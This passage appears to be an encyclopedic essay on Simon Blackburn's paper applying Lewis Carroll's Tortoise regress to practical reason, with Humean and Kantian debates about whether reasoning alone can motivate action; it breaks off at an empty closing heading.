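# Simon Blackburn's "Practical Tortoise Raising": Carroll's regress applied to practical reason

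## Carroll's regress and the question of what moves the will

The English philosopher Simon Blackburn published "Practical Tortoise Raising" in the journal *Mind* in October 1995. The paper is about practical reason, the kind of thinking that ends in action rather than belief. Blackburn asks whether facts and reasoning alone could ever bring a person to a decision, and he agrees with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume that they could not. His argument depends on a puzzle about logic that was then a hundred years old.

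### The dialogue

The puzzle is the work of Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books, who taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles catch up with the Tortoise at last and sit down on its back. They get talking about the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which shows how to build an equilateral triangle on a given line. The Tortoise picks out one small piece of the reasoning, which comes to this:

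(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Both of them agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as a reader who accepts A and B but has not yet accepted a further claim, and to force it, logically, to accept Z. The further claim is:

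(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles naturally asks it to accept C. The Tortoise is happy to, as long as he writes C in his notebook along with the others. Achilles now expects to get Z. But the notebook holds three premises at this point, and the Tortoise remarks that somebody could accept all three and still fail to see that

(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D too, once Achilles has written it down, and then asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles answers that Logic would "take you by the throat" and leave the Tortoise no choice. The Tortoise has him write that down as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

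Let Γ stand for everything in the notebook at any point. Achilles's next entry is always "if everything in Γ is true, Z must be true". Writing it adds a line to Γ, and he has not yet written the conditional for this longer Γ. The Tortoise accepts every entry, so the series, which philosophers call Carroll's regress, never ends.

The premises Achilles adds all fail to help for the same reason. A and B already entail Z, so adding C, the premise that they do, cannot make the argument any stronger. C might be useful to a reader who had overlooked the connection, but the Tortoise has not overlooked it. Achilles wants the Tortoise to infer Z from the premises, and however many he adds, the Tortoise still has to make that inference.

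Carroll offers no moral, and nobody answered him in print during his lifetime. Moktefi and Abeles (2016), in a collection of essays also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that his earlier barbershop puzzle, by contrast, drew immediate replies from serious logicians. Philosophers have written about the Tortoise ever since Carroll's dialogue appeared, but Moktefi and Abeles judge that no solution has won general acceptance. Carroll's only known comments on the paradox are in his letters to G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*. In an 1894 letter, he explained that the paradox depends on treating the truth of a conditional's if-clause, the truth of its then-clause, and the validity of the step between them as "three distinct propositions".

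### Rules and premises

Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, finds in that letter what has become the usual diagnosis, which distinguishes the premises one reasons from and the rules of inference one follows while reasoning. The standard example of a rule is modus ponens, which allows one to pass from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The Tortoise asks Achilles to add the rule as a premise, and once Achilles writes it in the notebook, it is just another thing to reason from. On this view, the regress never starts if one keeps rules and premises apart. It is hard to deny that this is part of the explanation, but the letter supports it only up to a point, because Carroll calls the validity of the step a proposition, and a proposition can be written down in a notebook.

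Bertrand Russell made a related distinction in 1903 between "implies" and "therefore". Someone who says "P, therefore Q" asserts both P and Q, while someone who says "if P then Q" asserts neither. So Achilles cannot draw a conclusion just by collecting more if-then statements.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known version of the diagnosis in "Knowing How and Knowing That", his 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society. Ryle replaced the Tortoise with a slow pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion but does not see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil agrees and recites this along with the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and that knowing any number of truths is not enough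 to give someone that ability. He called the error behind such regresses a "type-mistake". When people hear that someone argued shrewdly or methodically, they imagine a second, inner act of theorising alongside the arguing, but the adverb only describes how the person argued.

In *Logic and Professor Ryle*, Colburn finds the most detailed statement of the view in Ryle's later paper "'If', 'So', and 'Because'" (1950). There Ryle compares accepting a conditional to having a railway ticket. A ticket from London to Oxford entitles its holder to make the journey, but she can keep it for years without using it. A second ticket certifying that the first is valid will not bring her any closer to Oxford.

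Peter Geach thought this conceded too much to the Tortoise. He objected that if an inference is valid, the reasoner needs neither an extra premise nor a licence. Corine Besson argues in *Knowing how to reason logically* (2021) that treating logical competence as a skill does little to avoid the regress and doesn't explain well how ordinary people use what they know when they reason. So the distinction between rule and premise seems secure, but Ryle's account of what it is to have a rule is much more open to dispute.

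### What follows, what one ought to believe, and what one will believe

Even with the distinction in place there is something odd about the Tortoise, who has agreed all along that the argument is valid. Engel separates three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Do A and B entail Z?
2. Given good reasons to believe A and B, is it reasonable to believe Z?
3. If it is reasonable to believe Z, what is supposed to get a person actually to believe it?

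Accepting that A and B entail Z does not settle whether to believe Z. A reader might accept A and B, then measure the triangle carefully and find one side longer than the other. A and B still entail Z, but the sensible response may be to doubt B rather than believe Z. In *Change in View* (1986), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman stressed this difference between what follows from a set of claims and what one should believe.

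Answering yes to the second question does not settle the third either. A mother may see that the evidence that her son has been stealing is overwhelming, agree that anyone in her position ought to believe it, and still not believe it. This failure resembles akrasia, or weakness of will, which is failing to do what one judges one ought to do. Engel suggests that the Tortoise may be a sort of akratic about inference, since it sees what it ought to conclude but does not conclude it.

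Max Black denied that such a gap is possible when the argument is this short. On his view, anyone who seems to understand and accept "P" and "if P then Q" without accepting "Q" is either insincere or does not know what "if" means. This is plausible for ordinary people and very simple arguments, but it does not help Achilles much. If accepting the premises partly consists in being ready to draw the conclusion, he cannot use the premises to produce that readiness, because the Tortoise must already have it in order to accept them.

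### Belief, desire and action

Engel describes the doubt that remains as scepticism about the force of logical reasons, and he compares it with an older doubt about action. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gave reason two tasks, which are to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover matters of fact, above all what causes what. He thought that reasoning of either kind could direct a concern someone already had, but could not supply the first one. When a merchant adds up her accounts, the total affects what she does because she wants to pay her debts. The discovery that a stove is hot matters to somebody who minds being burnt. If a person is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, Hume thought, learning that one produces the other will not move her to act.

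Hume expressed this by calling reason the slave of the passions. Blackburn thinks that critics misread the passage. In a piece for The Stone, the *New York Times* philosophy column, quoted in *Hume and reasons* (2011), he paraphrases it as the claim that reason "by itself is inert". The word "inert" also appears in the debate about Ryle. The philosopher Jason Stanley, whose objection is set out in *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012), supposes that Ryle simply assumed that knowledge of truths is inert, in the sense that it produces no behaviour. If Stanley is right, Ryle's lesson about inference rests on something very like Hume's view of action, and so can't be used as independent support for that view.

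Modern followers of Hume usually explain the difference between belief and desire by their "direction of fit". Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, credits Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) with making the distinction popular. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up word for word the same. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot fix it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to change when it does not match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because the person who has it tries to change the world to match.

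In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith, once Blackburn's doctoral student, used direction of fit to defend the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone cannot motivate and that every action also needs a desire. Smith argues that someone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to be brought to fit. A state of that sort is a desire, whereas a belief has to fit the world. "Desire" here covers any state that disposes an agent to act, including concerns, preferences and intentions, so a man who grimly keeps a promise he regrets making still counts as desiring to keep it. Opponents tend to resist the sharp division between beliefs and desires, because a single state of mind might have both directions of fit.

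### Four positions on moral judgement

Normative judgements are judgements about what one ought to do, has reason to do, or would do best to do. They are awkward for this picture because they seem to belong on both sides of it. "Torture is wrong" has the grammar of a plain statement of fact, but it also seems closely connected to how the speaker is disposed to act. Cognitivists take the grammar at face value and hold that normative judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Expressivists hold that they express attitudes such as approval or planning and do not primarily describe facts. On the simplest version of expressivism, a person who says that torture is wrong is voicing her feelings about torture.

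A separate dispute is about whether moral judgement necessarily motivates. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always does so to some degree, at least in a rational agent. The motivation can be outweighed, so a person can think lying wrong, feel some pull towards honesty, and still lie. Motivational externalists hold that the link is contingent. They accept that most people care about doing right, but think a person could sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Internalists often reply that such a person does not really make the judgement, or does not grasp the word "wrong". Black said much the same about people who accept an argument's premises but will not draw its conclusion.

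Internalism and the Humean theory together yield a short argument for expressivism. Moral judgements bring motivation with them, and beliefs alone do not, so moral judgements cannot be merely beliefs. A cognitivist has to reject one of the premises or find a flaw in the inference. Besson notes that philosophers commonly think expressivism and internalism fit well together because motivation appears to require something like a desire.

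### Where the paper comes from

Blackburn had long been an expressivist when he wrote "Practical Tortoise Raising". In *Spreading the Word* (1984) and *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993), he had defended what he called quasi-realism, the project of showing that someone who starts from attitudes can still earn the right to speak of moral truth. The paper appeared in number 416 of *Mind* (pages 695 to 711), directly after a reprint of Carroll's dialogue for its centenary. The same issue included Timothy Smiley's *A Tale of Two Tortoises* and an essay by G. F. Schueler that constructs a practical counterpart to the dialogue independently of Blackburn.

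In 2010 Oxford University Press published a volume of Blackburn's papers titled after this one, *Practical Tortoise Raising and Other Philosophical Essays*. His expressivism had shifted somewhat by then. Whiting (2011), who reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, reports that Blackburn now granted that people can state truths when they use evaluative language. Blackburn wanted to explain, without appealing to values, how people came to talk in that way and what the talk does for them. Whiting was not sure that this kind of explanation was compatible with accepting evaluative truths. If one can account for everything people do with the word "wrong" without mentioning wrongness, it is at least tempting to conclude that there is no such property, and Blackburn did not want to say that.

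## Blackburn's argument that premises alone cannot move an agent

Blackburn keeps Carroll's two characters, but his Achilles wants the Tortoise to do something rather than believe something. He thinks that no deliberation ends in a decision without something beyond facts and reasoning, which he calls a "brute extra".

### A night on the lawn

An invented case shows how the conversation goes. The Tortoise is sitting on a lawn one November evening, and Achilles would like it to move to the garden shed. He opens his notebook and gets it to agree to two facts:

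(1) There will be a hard frost tonight, and it will kill any tortoise that stays on the lawn.

(2) The shed is warm, open and ten yards away.

The Tortoise checks the forecast, agrees, and stays where it is. Achilles supposes that it has not put the two facts together, so he adds a comparison:

(3) Going to the shed is better than staying on the lawn.

The Tortoise accepts this too, and says it would give any other tortoise the same advice. It still doesn't move. Achilles gets firmer:

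(4) You ought to go to the shed.

(5) It would be irrational not to go.

The Tortoise accepts (4). After (5), it remarks that Achilles now has a very full description of an irrational tortoise, and settles down on the grass.

Better evidence wouldn't help Achilles, because the Tortoise doubts nothing he has written. The Tortoise also isn't hiding a reason for staying. If it preferred a night under the stars to a longer life, it could have disputed (3), and they could have argued about that.

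Entry (5) looks the most forceful of the five. Philosophers often say that someone who recognises a reason must be moved by it "on pain of irrationality". In a later essay, *The Majesty of Reason* (2010), Blackburn asks how painful irrationality is supposed to be. A walker who steps round a snake is worried about being bitten, not about being irrational. A Tortoise that cared about being rational might well get up when it heard (5), but then its caring would have made the difference, and Achilles cannot make it care by writing in a notebook.

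### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent who is deliberating takes in facts about her situation and makes judgements about what those facts favour.
2. Each of these facts and judgements can go into the notebook as a premise for her to accept.
3. She can accept everything in the notebook and still have no inclination to act.
4. A further premise, even one saying that the earlier premises settle the matter, only makes the notebook longer, and step 3 applies to the longer notebook too.
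5. So accepting premises, however many, is never enough to make an agent act.
6. People do sometimes deliberate and then act.
7. When they do, then, something is present besides the premises they accept.
8. This extra thing is a desire, in the broad sense.
9. Facts and reasoning cannot produce it by themselves.

Step 4 is Carroll's regress with an action in place of the conclusion. Step 3 can be disputed when the premise is an "ought", because many expressivists think that sincerely accepting (4) already involves some inclination to go.

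Blackburn puts the extra beyond the reach of argument because an argument, however far back it goes, has to start from something the agent already cares about. Suppose Achilles tried to argue for the extra by writing down that the Tortoise should care whether it freezes. The Tortoise would agree that it should, and still not care. If the argument did work on some other tortoise, a Humean would look for an earlier concern that the argument had appealed to, perhaps for its young, and that concern would then be the brute extra.

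Concerns that are "brute" in this sense can still have causes, such as hunger, fear or a good upbringing, and they can still be criticized. In the later essay Blackburn compares desires with beliefs. No belief can justify itself, but a person can test one belief against her other beliefs, and she can assess one desire in the light of her other desires. He thinks she cannot assess all her desires at once from a standpoint that relies on none of them.

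### Having a desire and being told about it

Achilles might feel that he has left out the obvious thing, and add:

(6) You want to survive the night.

If (6) is false, it is no use to Achilles. If it is true and the desire is working normally, the Tortoise would have set off for the shed after (1) and (2), and Achilles would never have needed to write (6). In an intermediate case, the Tortoise accepts (6) as information about itself, much as someone might take a therapist's word that she wants her father's approval. Whether she then does anything depends on the desire, and believing the therapist doesn't supply it.

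So a premise reporting a desire can't move an agent any more than the other premises can, unless she actually has the desire. Blackburn's example is a hungry person who notices a pie. Her hunger is the disposition that takes her from noticing the pie to reaching for it, usually without her reasoning from the fact that she is hungry to the conclusion that she should eat. It plays the role that Ryle gave to rules of inference.

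This is a little harder to see in ordinary speech, because people often mention wants when they give advice. Blackburn thinks "If we want him to come, we must write to him" means only that if he is to come, somebody must write, though it sounds like an inference from a state of mind. He also considers "if you're going to do the cleaning, you'll want to wear an apron". This just recommends an apron for cleaning, so one can sensibly say it to someone who doesn't want to wear one and isn't going to.

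Blackburn had already argued for this view of desire in *Ruling Passions* (1998), his book on practical reasoning. Jaffro (2010), in *Délibération et perfectionnement*, quotes Blackburn's list of what he attends to when he deliberates: the cost of the options, the quality of the food, how long the clothes will last, the fact that he has given his word. His desires are not on the list, although they explain why price and quality are. Blackburn likens the opposite view to the old mistake of thinking that people see only mental images, which stand between them and the world. He called the opposite view the characteristic error of a whole generation of theorists who wanted to go beyond Hume, and in 2010 he added that about a third of the next generation made it too.

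People sometimes think about their own desires. A smoker who is trying to stop, for example, may think constantly about her craving. Jaffro doesn't count this against Blackburn, because the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is another desire, the desire to be a different sort of person. When she deliberates, she treats the craving as one of the facts she has to deal with, and her wish to be rid of it makes her throw the cigarettes away.

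### From the weak conclusion to the strong one

Step 5 is the weak conclusion that accepting premises is not yet being moved. Steps 8 and 9 together make the strong conclusion that a desire moves us and that reason cannot produce this desire. A Kantian could accept everything through step 7 without much discomfort. The argument moves from the weak conclusion to the strong one after that step, and it is hard to see how the Tortoise's regress supports the move.

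The first step to examine is step 8. Carroll's Tortoise lacked a readiness to draw the conclusion, and few readers have decided that it needed a desire to believe Z. The practical Tortoise may similarly lack a readiness to do what it judges best, and perhaps that readiness is part of being rational. Blackburn can correctly reply that a readiness to act is a desire in the broad sense. But this makes step 8 true more or less by definition, so it cannot be used to show whether the readiness is independent of reason.

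The argument therefore depends on step 9, and step 9 depends on what "reason" includes. If reason supplies only premises, step 9 follows, since whatever moves the agent is not a premise. But inferring Z from A and B isn't a premise either, and it seems as good an example of reasoning as any. Someone who counts inferring as part of reason can ask why getting up and going to the shed because of (4) could not also be part of it. Blackburn needs a separate argument to exclude the action. Hume's limits on reason provide one and Smith's argument from direction of fit is another, but neither depends on Carroll's regress.

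### Does belief need a push too?

In 1998 Pascal Engel argued that the point applies to belief as well as action. Carroll's Tortoise already has every reason anyone could give it for believing Z, so if it comes to believe Z, something other than a further reason must cause it to. Engel concluded that belief, too, needs a brute push. Hume might have accepted this, since he thought that custom rather than argument leads people to expect the future to resemble the past.

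Engel's extension is awkward for the strong conclusion, though. If belief and action both need a push, then the need for one doesn't distinguish the will. The push behind a belief is presumably not a desire, either, since a diner who adds up the bill and believes the total needn't want it to be that much. A Humean could say that the ability to reason includes the push in the case of belief, but then a Kantian will say the same about action. The Humean could instead say that logic is no better than morality at moving an agent. That position is at least consistent, but it is a scepticism about reasoning in general, and Blackburn set out to show something about the will.

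Pimentel (2003), in *O desafio da tartaruga humeana* ("The challenge of the Humean tortoise"), instead argues that Blackburn's Tortoise poses a harder challenge than present-day Humeans do. Those Humeans usually accept hypothetical reasons, which depend on what the agent wants, and they challenge their opponents to show that there are any categorical reasons, which apply to her whatever she wants. Pimentel thinks the Tortoise doesn't quite fit this camp because it goes back to Hume's own position that only passions, and not reasons of either kind, move people.

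The treatment of (6) supports this. Achilles could write that the Tortoise wants to live, that the shed is its only chance, and that it therefore has a reason to go. This is clearly a hypothetical reason, yet writing it in the notebook has no more effect than writing the "ought" did. Still, "only passions move us" is easy to take too far, since a frost warning does send a tortoise indoors if the tortoise minds freezing. Pimentel's reading is safest as the claim that a reason moves only an agent who is already disposed to respond to it.

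### The charioteer and the crew

Miguens (2002), in *Blackburn e Hume, razão e paixões*, describes *Ruling Passions* as an attempt at a general theory of practical reasoning, in the tradition of Hume and Adam Smith that bases morality on sentiment. One might also look there for the missing support for step 9. Jaffro points out that a Humean who simply assumes that reason is powerless will not persuade a Kantian, who assumes the opposite. In the book, Blackburn tries to avoid this problem by arguing from how people actually deliberate.

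The book's cover adapts Dürer's woodcut of a triumphal chariot, which recalls Plato's picture of the soul as a charioteer with two horses, in which reason drives and must watch the passions that pull. Blackburn thinks there is no driver. Our desires, emotions and settled traits, some of which deserve to be called virtues, adjust to one another and steer together, like a crew without a captain. His main target is the American Kantian Christine Korsgaard, who describes noticing a desire, stepping back from it, and asking whether it is really a reason to act. Blackburn objects that this requires a small official inside each of us who inspects desires and approves or rejects them. One might add that this official, much like the Tortoise, could have a complete report of what we desire and would still need to care about some of it.

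Jaffro agrees that nobody can veto a desire on the spot in this way, but he denies that Plato or his followers thought otherwise. He reads the chariot alongside another image, Hercules at the crossroads choosing between virtue and pleasure, and takes both to be about a long course of self-improvement. The charioteer has to acquire his authority by gradually changing what he is inclined to do. If this is right, reflection can shape desires, though it may take years. A Humean will answer that nobody starts on such a course unless she already wants to be better. That is plausible, but it still leaves reason with much more influence than "inert" suggests.

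Jaffro also separates Blackburn's claim that deliberating is not supervising one's desires from his claim that moral values are projections of desires onto the world. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, so even a complete refutation of the inner official would not establish the Humean view of value. It would not establish step 9 either, because reason may have helped form our desires even if we look at the world and not at our desires when we deliberate.

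### Reasons without a lever

In his later *The Majesty of Reason*, Blackburn opposes philosophers who hoped that reason would give them "a special lever with which to dislodge their vices", where "their" refers to people who choose badly. He accepts that there are reasons. On his account, to call one thing a reason for another is to endorse a movement of the mind from the first to the second. A diner who avoids a restaurant because it is expensive is guided by a reason, but if she avoids it because it reminds her of an evening with her stepmother, that may be mere association.

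This lets Blackburn say things that Humeans are often thought unable to say. Bernard Williams found it difficult to hold that a confirmed domestic abuser has a reason to stop if nothing in the man's own outlook could lead him to. Blackburn holds that the man has an excellent reason to stop, even if he will never see it, because it would be far better if he were moved to stop. On the same account, the Tortoise has an excellent reason to go to the shed, though telling it so is still useless.

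Warren Quinn imagined a man with a bare disposition to switch on any radio he finds switched off, and argued that this disposition gives the man no reason to do so. Blackburn agrees, and says the desire explains the man's action but was never meant to justify it. The rest of us decide separately, from our own concerns, whether to approve of him, and most of us would find the habit pointless and rather irritating.

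Blackburn returns to the snake on the path when he argues with Derek Parfit, who wrote that other animals can act on desires and beliefs but that only we can respond to reasons. Blackburn's dog gets out of the snake's way as fast as he does, and for the same reason. Since the dog does this without making any judgement about reasons, such a judgement doesn't seem always necessary for sensible action. It doesn't seem to be enough either, because the Tortoise makes all the right judgements and still doesn't move. This leaves open whether such a judgement ever moves anyone, and people do at least seem to act sometimes because they have decided that they ought to.

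The person in the essay who most resembles the Tortoise is Sally, a girl who scrapes her nails on a blackboard because it upsets Molly. One can ask how Sally would like it if Molly played the bagpipes at her, but Sally may be counting on Molly's good nature, or on their parents to stop it. One can make her look at how distressed Molly is, but upsetting Molly was her reason for scraping the blackboard. Blackburn says there is nothing wrong with Sally's understanding, and that only moral philosophers would look for the fault in her head rather than her heart.

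Sally is more believable than the Tortoise but a less pure case, because she has a strong desire of her own, to annoy Molly, and Blackburn never says that she accepts that she ought to stop. She is therefore good evidence that a person can know all the facts and be unmoved, but much weaker evidence that someone could also accept that they ought to act and still be unmoved. Blackburn's practical advice is that her parents might make more of her, be careful about praising Molly in front of her, and give her fewer occasions for jealousy.

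## Kantian replies and the rules of practical rationality

A critic of Blackburn can reply that having a desire, like accepting premises, may fail to get the Tortoise off the lawn. Suppose the Tortoise wants to survive the night and believes that going to the shed is the only way to do so. It might still not put the two together, and so stay where it is. The critic can then say that a Humean has as much trouble as anyone else explaining how the Tortoise gets from its desire and belief to an action.

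In their introduction to *Ethics and Practical Reason*, Cullity and Gaut (1997) describe an agent who wants an end and reasonably believes that a certain action is the best means to it, but has no wish to perform that action. They claim that such an agent would obviously be irrational, though not that one has ever existed. Hume could not agree, because on his view an action is irrational only if it rests on an irrational belief, and her beliefs are reasonable.

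### Desire as a disposition

The best Humean answer is that the critic has treated desire as another premise. Blackburn takes desire to be a disposition to act, so a desire to survive would itself dispose the Tortoise, given its belief about the shed, to go there. If the Tortoise has no competing desire and still doesn't go, that is good evidence that it does not want to survive, even if it tells Achilles that it does.

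This stops the regress, but it makes the irrational agent hard to describe. Dispositions don't always show: a fragile glass packed in straw may survive a fall, and someone who is badly depressed may want to get well and still not ring the doctor. A Humean can allow for this by saying that desires *normally* lead to action, and can then explain why the depressed person doesn't ring. It is less clear that he can criticise the failure, since a glass that doesn't break has not made a mistake.

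If desire and action are strictly linked, nobody can break the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. If the link is loose, people can break the rule, but the Humean has to explain what is wrong with doing so. In *Against All Reason?* (2009), Stephen Finlay argues that everyone faces a similar problem, not just Humeans. He thinks such a rule must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can also violate. He finds no version that meets both conditions, so he concludes that reason contains no such rule and that the demand to take particular means comes from our desires.

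Peter Railton defends a view similar to the dispositional answer. In *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, Tanyi (2017) reports Railton's view that much of our rational activity has to be automatic, and that we rely on our senses, memories and desires by default, without first judging them reliable. Tanyi replies that even automatic action depends on standing judgements about what counts as a good ground, which a person in great distress might start to question. This reply seems too quick, because being able to question a habit doesn't show that the habit rested on a judgement.

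### Korsgaard on willing an end

Christine Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) is about the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means they believe necessary to an end they intend, or else give up the end. Most philosophers accept the principle without asking why it binds anyone. Korsgaard argues that empiricists in Hume's tradition cannot explain how it guides us, and that rationalists, who treat it as a fact about reasons, cannot explain how it motivates us.

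Against the empiricists, she argues that on their account nobody can violate the principle. If a person's end is just whatever she is moved to pursue, then any failure to take the means shows that it was not her end. Nor is it enough for desires and beliefs to produce suitable actions reliably, since conditioning could do that. Korsgaard wants the agent to act because she herself sees how her end bears on what she should do. Tanyi thinks the charge that nobody could violate the empiricist's principle fails, but her argument against the rationalists interests him more, and it is much closer to Carroll. He sets it out roughly as follows:

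1. The rationalist says it is a fact that people have reason to take the means to their ends.
2. The agent asks why she should apply this fact when she acts.
3. The rationalist answers that taking the means to her ends is itself one of her ends, perhaps a necessary one, and that the action in question serves it.
4. This gives her a reason only if she has reason to take the means to that end, which is the fact she was asking about.

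The rationalist can replace the end in step 3 with doing good, or with doing whatever reasons support, but the agent still has to get from the end to the means. People use the instrumental principle to apply what they know, so it cannot be just another thing they know and have yet to apply.

Korsgaard argues instead that following the principle is part of willing an end. She takes this from Kant, who thought that to will a result is to think of oneself as causing it, and therefore as using some means. A woman who has decided to cross a river has already committed herself to wading, swimming or finding a boat, and doesn't have to consult a principle connecting the crossing with the boat. Korsgaard still defends the idea in *How We Can Be Free*, a paper accepted in 2025, where she argues that conformity to both this principle and the moral law is constitutive of action.

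The Tortoise agrees that going to the shed would be best, but it has not willed any end, even survival, so it can stay on the lawn without violating the instrumental principle. Korsgaard also argues that this principle binds nobody unless there are ends people ought to have. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, partly agrees, since he denies that anyone has to take the means to an end she merely happens to desire. If survival is one of the ends we ought to have, the Tortoise is at fault for not willing it. But if Achilles tells it so, he only adds another premise to his notebook.

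Korsgaard seems to have moved towards this more modest reading of her own argument. Tanyi notes that her earlier writings usually present the trouble with rationalism as a lack of motivation. By 2009, she said that the dispute with Hume over whether moral perception can motivate "may just be a standoff", and asked why the principle binds us. Her account plausibly describes what people commit themselves to when they will something, but it does not show that reason can get them to will it.

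Blackburn answers the Kantian argument in *The Majesty of Reason*. He thinks Kant was nearly right that anyone who fully wills an end wills the known means, and infers that there may be no rule here to break. His example is a man who agrees to a game of golf but doesn't see about clubs or put petrol in the car, and later is sitting in front of the television. As time passes, Blackburn says, it gets harder to tell whether the man intends to play, and there may be no definite answer. The man is unreliable, weak-willed and a nuisance to anyone waiting for him, but Blackburn sees no need to add that he has broken a special law of reason.

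The example suits Blackburn because the man has done nothing toward playing golf. If he had packed his clubs and filled the tank, then sat down meaning to stay five minutes and remained there all afternoon, it would be much more natural to say that he intended to play golf and failed to follow through. A Kantian could then say that he violated the principle.

### Dreier's agent and one more desire

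James Dreier's "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality", in the same 1997 collection, applies Carroll's puzzle to desire. Dreier formulates a means-end rule, on which a person who desires something and believes that an action will achieve it ought to perform that action. He then considers an agent who rejects the rule. Such an agent might want to catch a train, believe that she will catch it if she leaves now, and feel no inclination to leave.

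Giving her a desire to comply with the rule would not help. She would then want to comply and believe that leaving now is the way to do it, but this is another desire paired with a belief about means, and such pairs do not move her. Adding a desire to act on her desire to comply would fail for the same reason.

She differs from a man who doesn't care about etiquette. If he acquires a desire to be polite, he will start writing thank-you letters, because he already takes the means to his ends, as other people do. Dreier concludes that the means-end rule has a special status. Its authority can't depend on a desire to comply with it, because without the rule no desire would give anyone a reason to do anything. He thinks a Humean can therefore accept that this rule applies to people whatever they want, while still doubting that moral rules do.

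Brunero (2005) disputes this use of the regress. In his view, instrumental rationality is a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means, and such a commitment cannot also be one of the things it combines. He thinks this explains why the extra desire doesn't help, but doesn't support the view that practical rationality consists only of taking means to ends. Cullity and Gaut similarly compare the means-end rule with modus ponens. Someone who accepts the premises must draw the conclusion or give up a premise, whether or not she wants to be logical. They suggest that once a Humean has accepted one practical rule of this kind, there may be others.

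Blackburn could object that, on his view of desire, nobody can describe Dreier's agent properly. If wanting to catch the train is being disposed to do what she thinks will let her catch it, she probably doesn't want to catch it. And if somebody gave her a desire to comply with the rule, she would be disposed to do whatever she thought complied with it, and so would leave for the station. The case is therefore a problem for Humeans who think that someone can have a desire without being disposed to act on it. It shows that such desires need something to make them effective, but not that a judgement about reasons would do this any better than a further desire.

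### Must reasons end in a desire?

In "Foundationalism and Practical Reason" (1997), Joseph Heath claims that Humeanism looks preferable to the Kantian view only if one assumes that justification has to end in foundations. For Humeans, reasons for action end in desires that need no reason. For example, a man who runs every morning may say that he does it for his health, and that he wants to be healthy because he hates being ill. Asked why he hates being ill, he probably has no further answer. Many philosophers reject the assumption that justification needs foundations when it comes to beliefs, which they think can support one another, and a Kantian can reject it about action too.

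Heath's claim has most force against Humeans who think that basic desires justify what people do. Blackburn does not think this. His account of how we assess desires is not foundational either, since he thinks we compare each desire with our others. He needs desire to explain why anyone acts, because a set of mutually supporting judgements could fail to move the Tortoise just as easily as a single judgement could.

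Thomas Nagel offers the Kantian a better way to resist in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepts that whenever someone is motivated to act, a desire is present, but as Cullity and Gaut explain, he denies that the desire always has to come first. If a woman helps a stranger because he is in pain, his pain may be her reason both for helping and for wanting to help, and she need not have had a suitable desire before she noticed him. So even if the extra is a desire, it doesn't follow that reason cannot produce it. Nagel's point leaves open the possibility that recognising a reason can move someone, but it doesn't establish that this ever happens. A Humean will suspect that the woman already cared about other people's pain.

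### Broome's normative requirements

John Broome's work makes it easier to say what is wrong with an agent who isn't moved. Broome (1999), in *Normative Requirements*, argues that rationality consists largely in following demands on combinations of attitudes, as well as in acting for reasons. He calls these demands normative requirements. Let O mean "it ought to be the case that", and let "p → q" be false only when p is true and q is false. Then "p requires q" implies

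O(p → q)

but does not imply

p → Oq.

A man might reason, "I shall open the wine. To open it, I must fetch the corkscrew. So I shall fetch the corkscrew." The first sentence expresses an intention, the second a belief, and the third a new intention. If p is his having the first intention and the belief, and q is his intending to fetch the corkscrew, then p requires q.

Suppose that the bottle belongs to his neighbour, and he ought to leave it alone. If p → Oq were true, then he ought to intend to fetch the corkscrew just because he planned to open the bottle and believed he needed the corkscrew to do it. He could justify the first step of a theft by planning the theft. O(p → q) doesn't have this result, because it only rules out having p without q. He can avoid that combination by intending to fetch the corkscrew, by dropping his plan, or by giving up the belief when he sees that the bottle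 has a screw cap. To conclude that he ought to intend to fetch the corkscrew (Oq), one also needs the premise that he ought to have both the plan and the belief (Op).

A requirement has to be more than O(p → q). In standard logics of "ought", if the man ought not to be in state p, then O(p → q) follows for any q, even his intending to stand on his head. His plan doesn't require that, so Broome takes "requires" to involve a direction, from p to q, that the formula leaves out.

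Much the same holds for Carroll's original Tortoise. Rationality requires a reader who sees that A and B entail Z either to believe Z or to give up one of the premises, and a reader who has measured the triangle can give up B. The practical Tortoise violates the requirement that Broome, in *Practical reason*, calls enkrasia, which is to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. It believes that it ought to go to the shed but doesn't intend to go. It could meet the requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the belief, and it is irrational because it does neither. Achilles doesn't need another premise to make this true, because the requirement applies to the attitudes the Tortoise already has.

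That is a real gain over the notebook, but it shows only that the Tortoise is at fault, without moving it to act. Blackburn can accept the verdict, since he allows that people who judge one thing best and do another are usually unreasonable, though he finds the word unhelpful. The Tortoise could also admit to being irrational and ask why it should mind. That may be a fair question, because Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, found no satisfactory argument that the requirements of rationality give people reasons to comply with them.

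### Blackburn on "if" and "ought"

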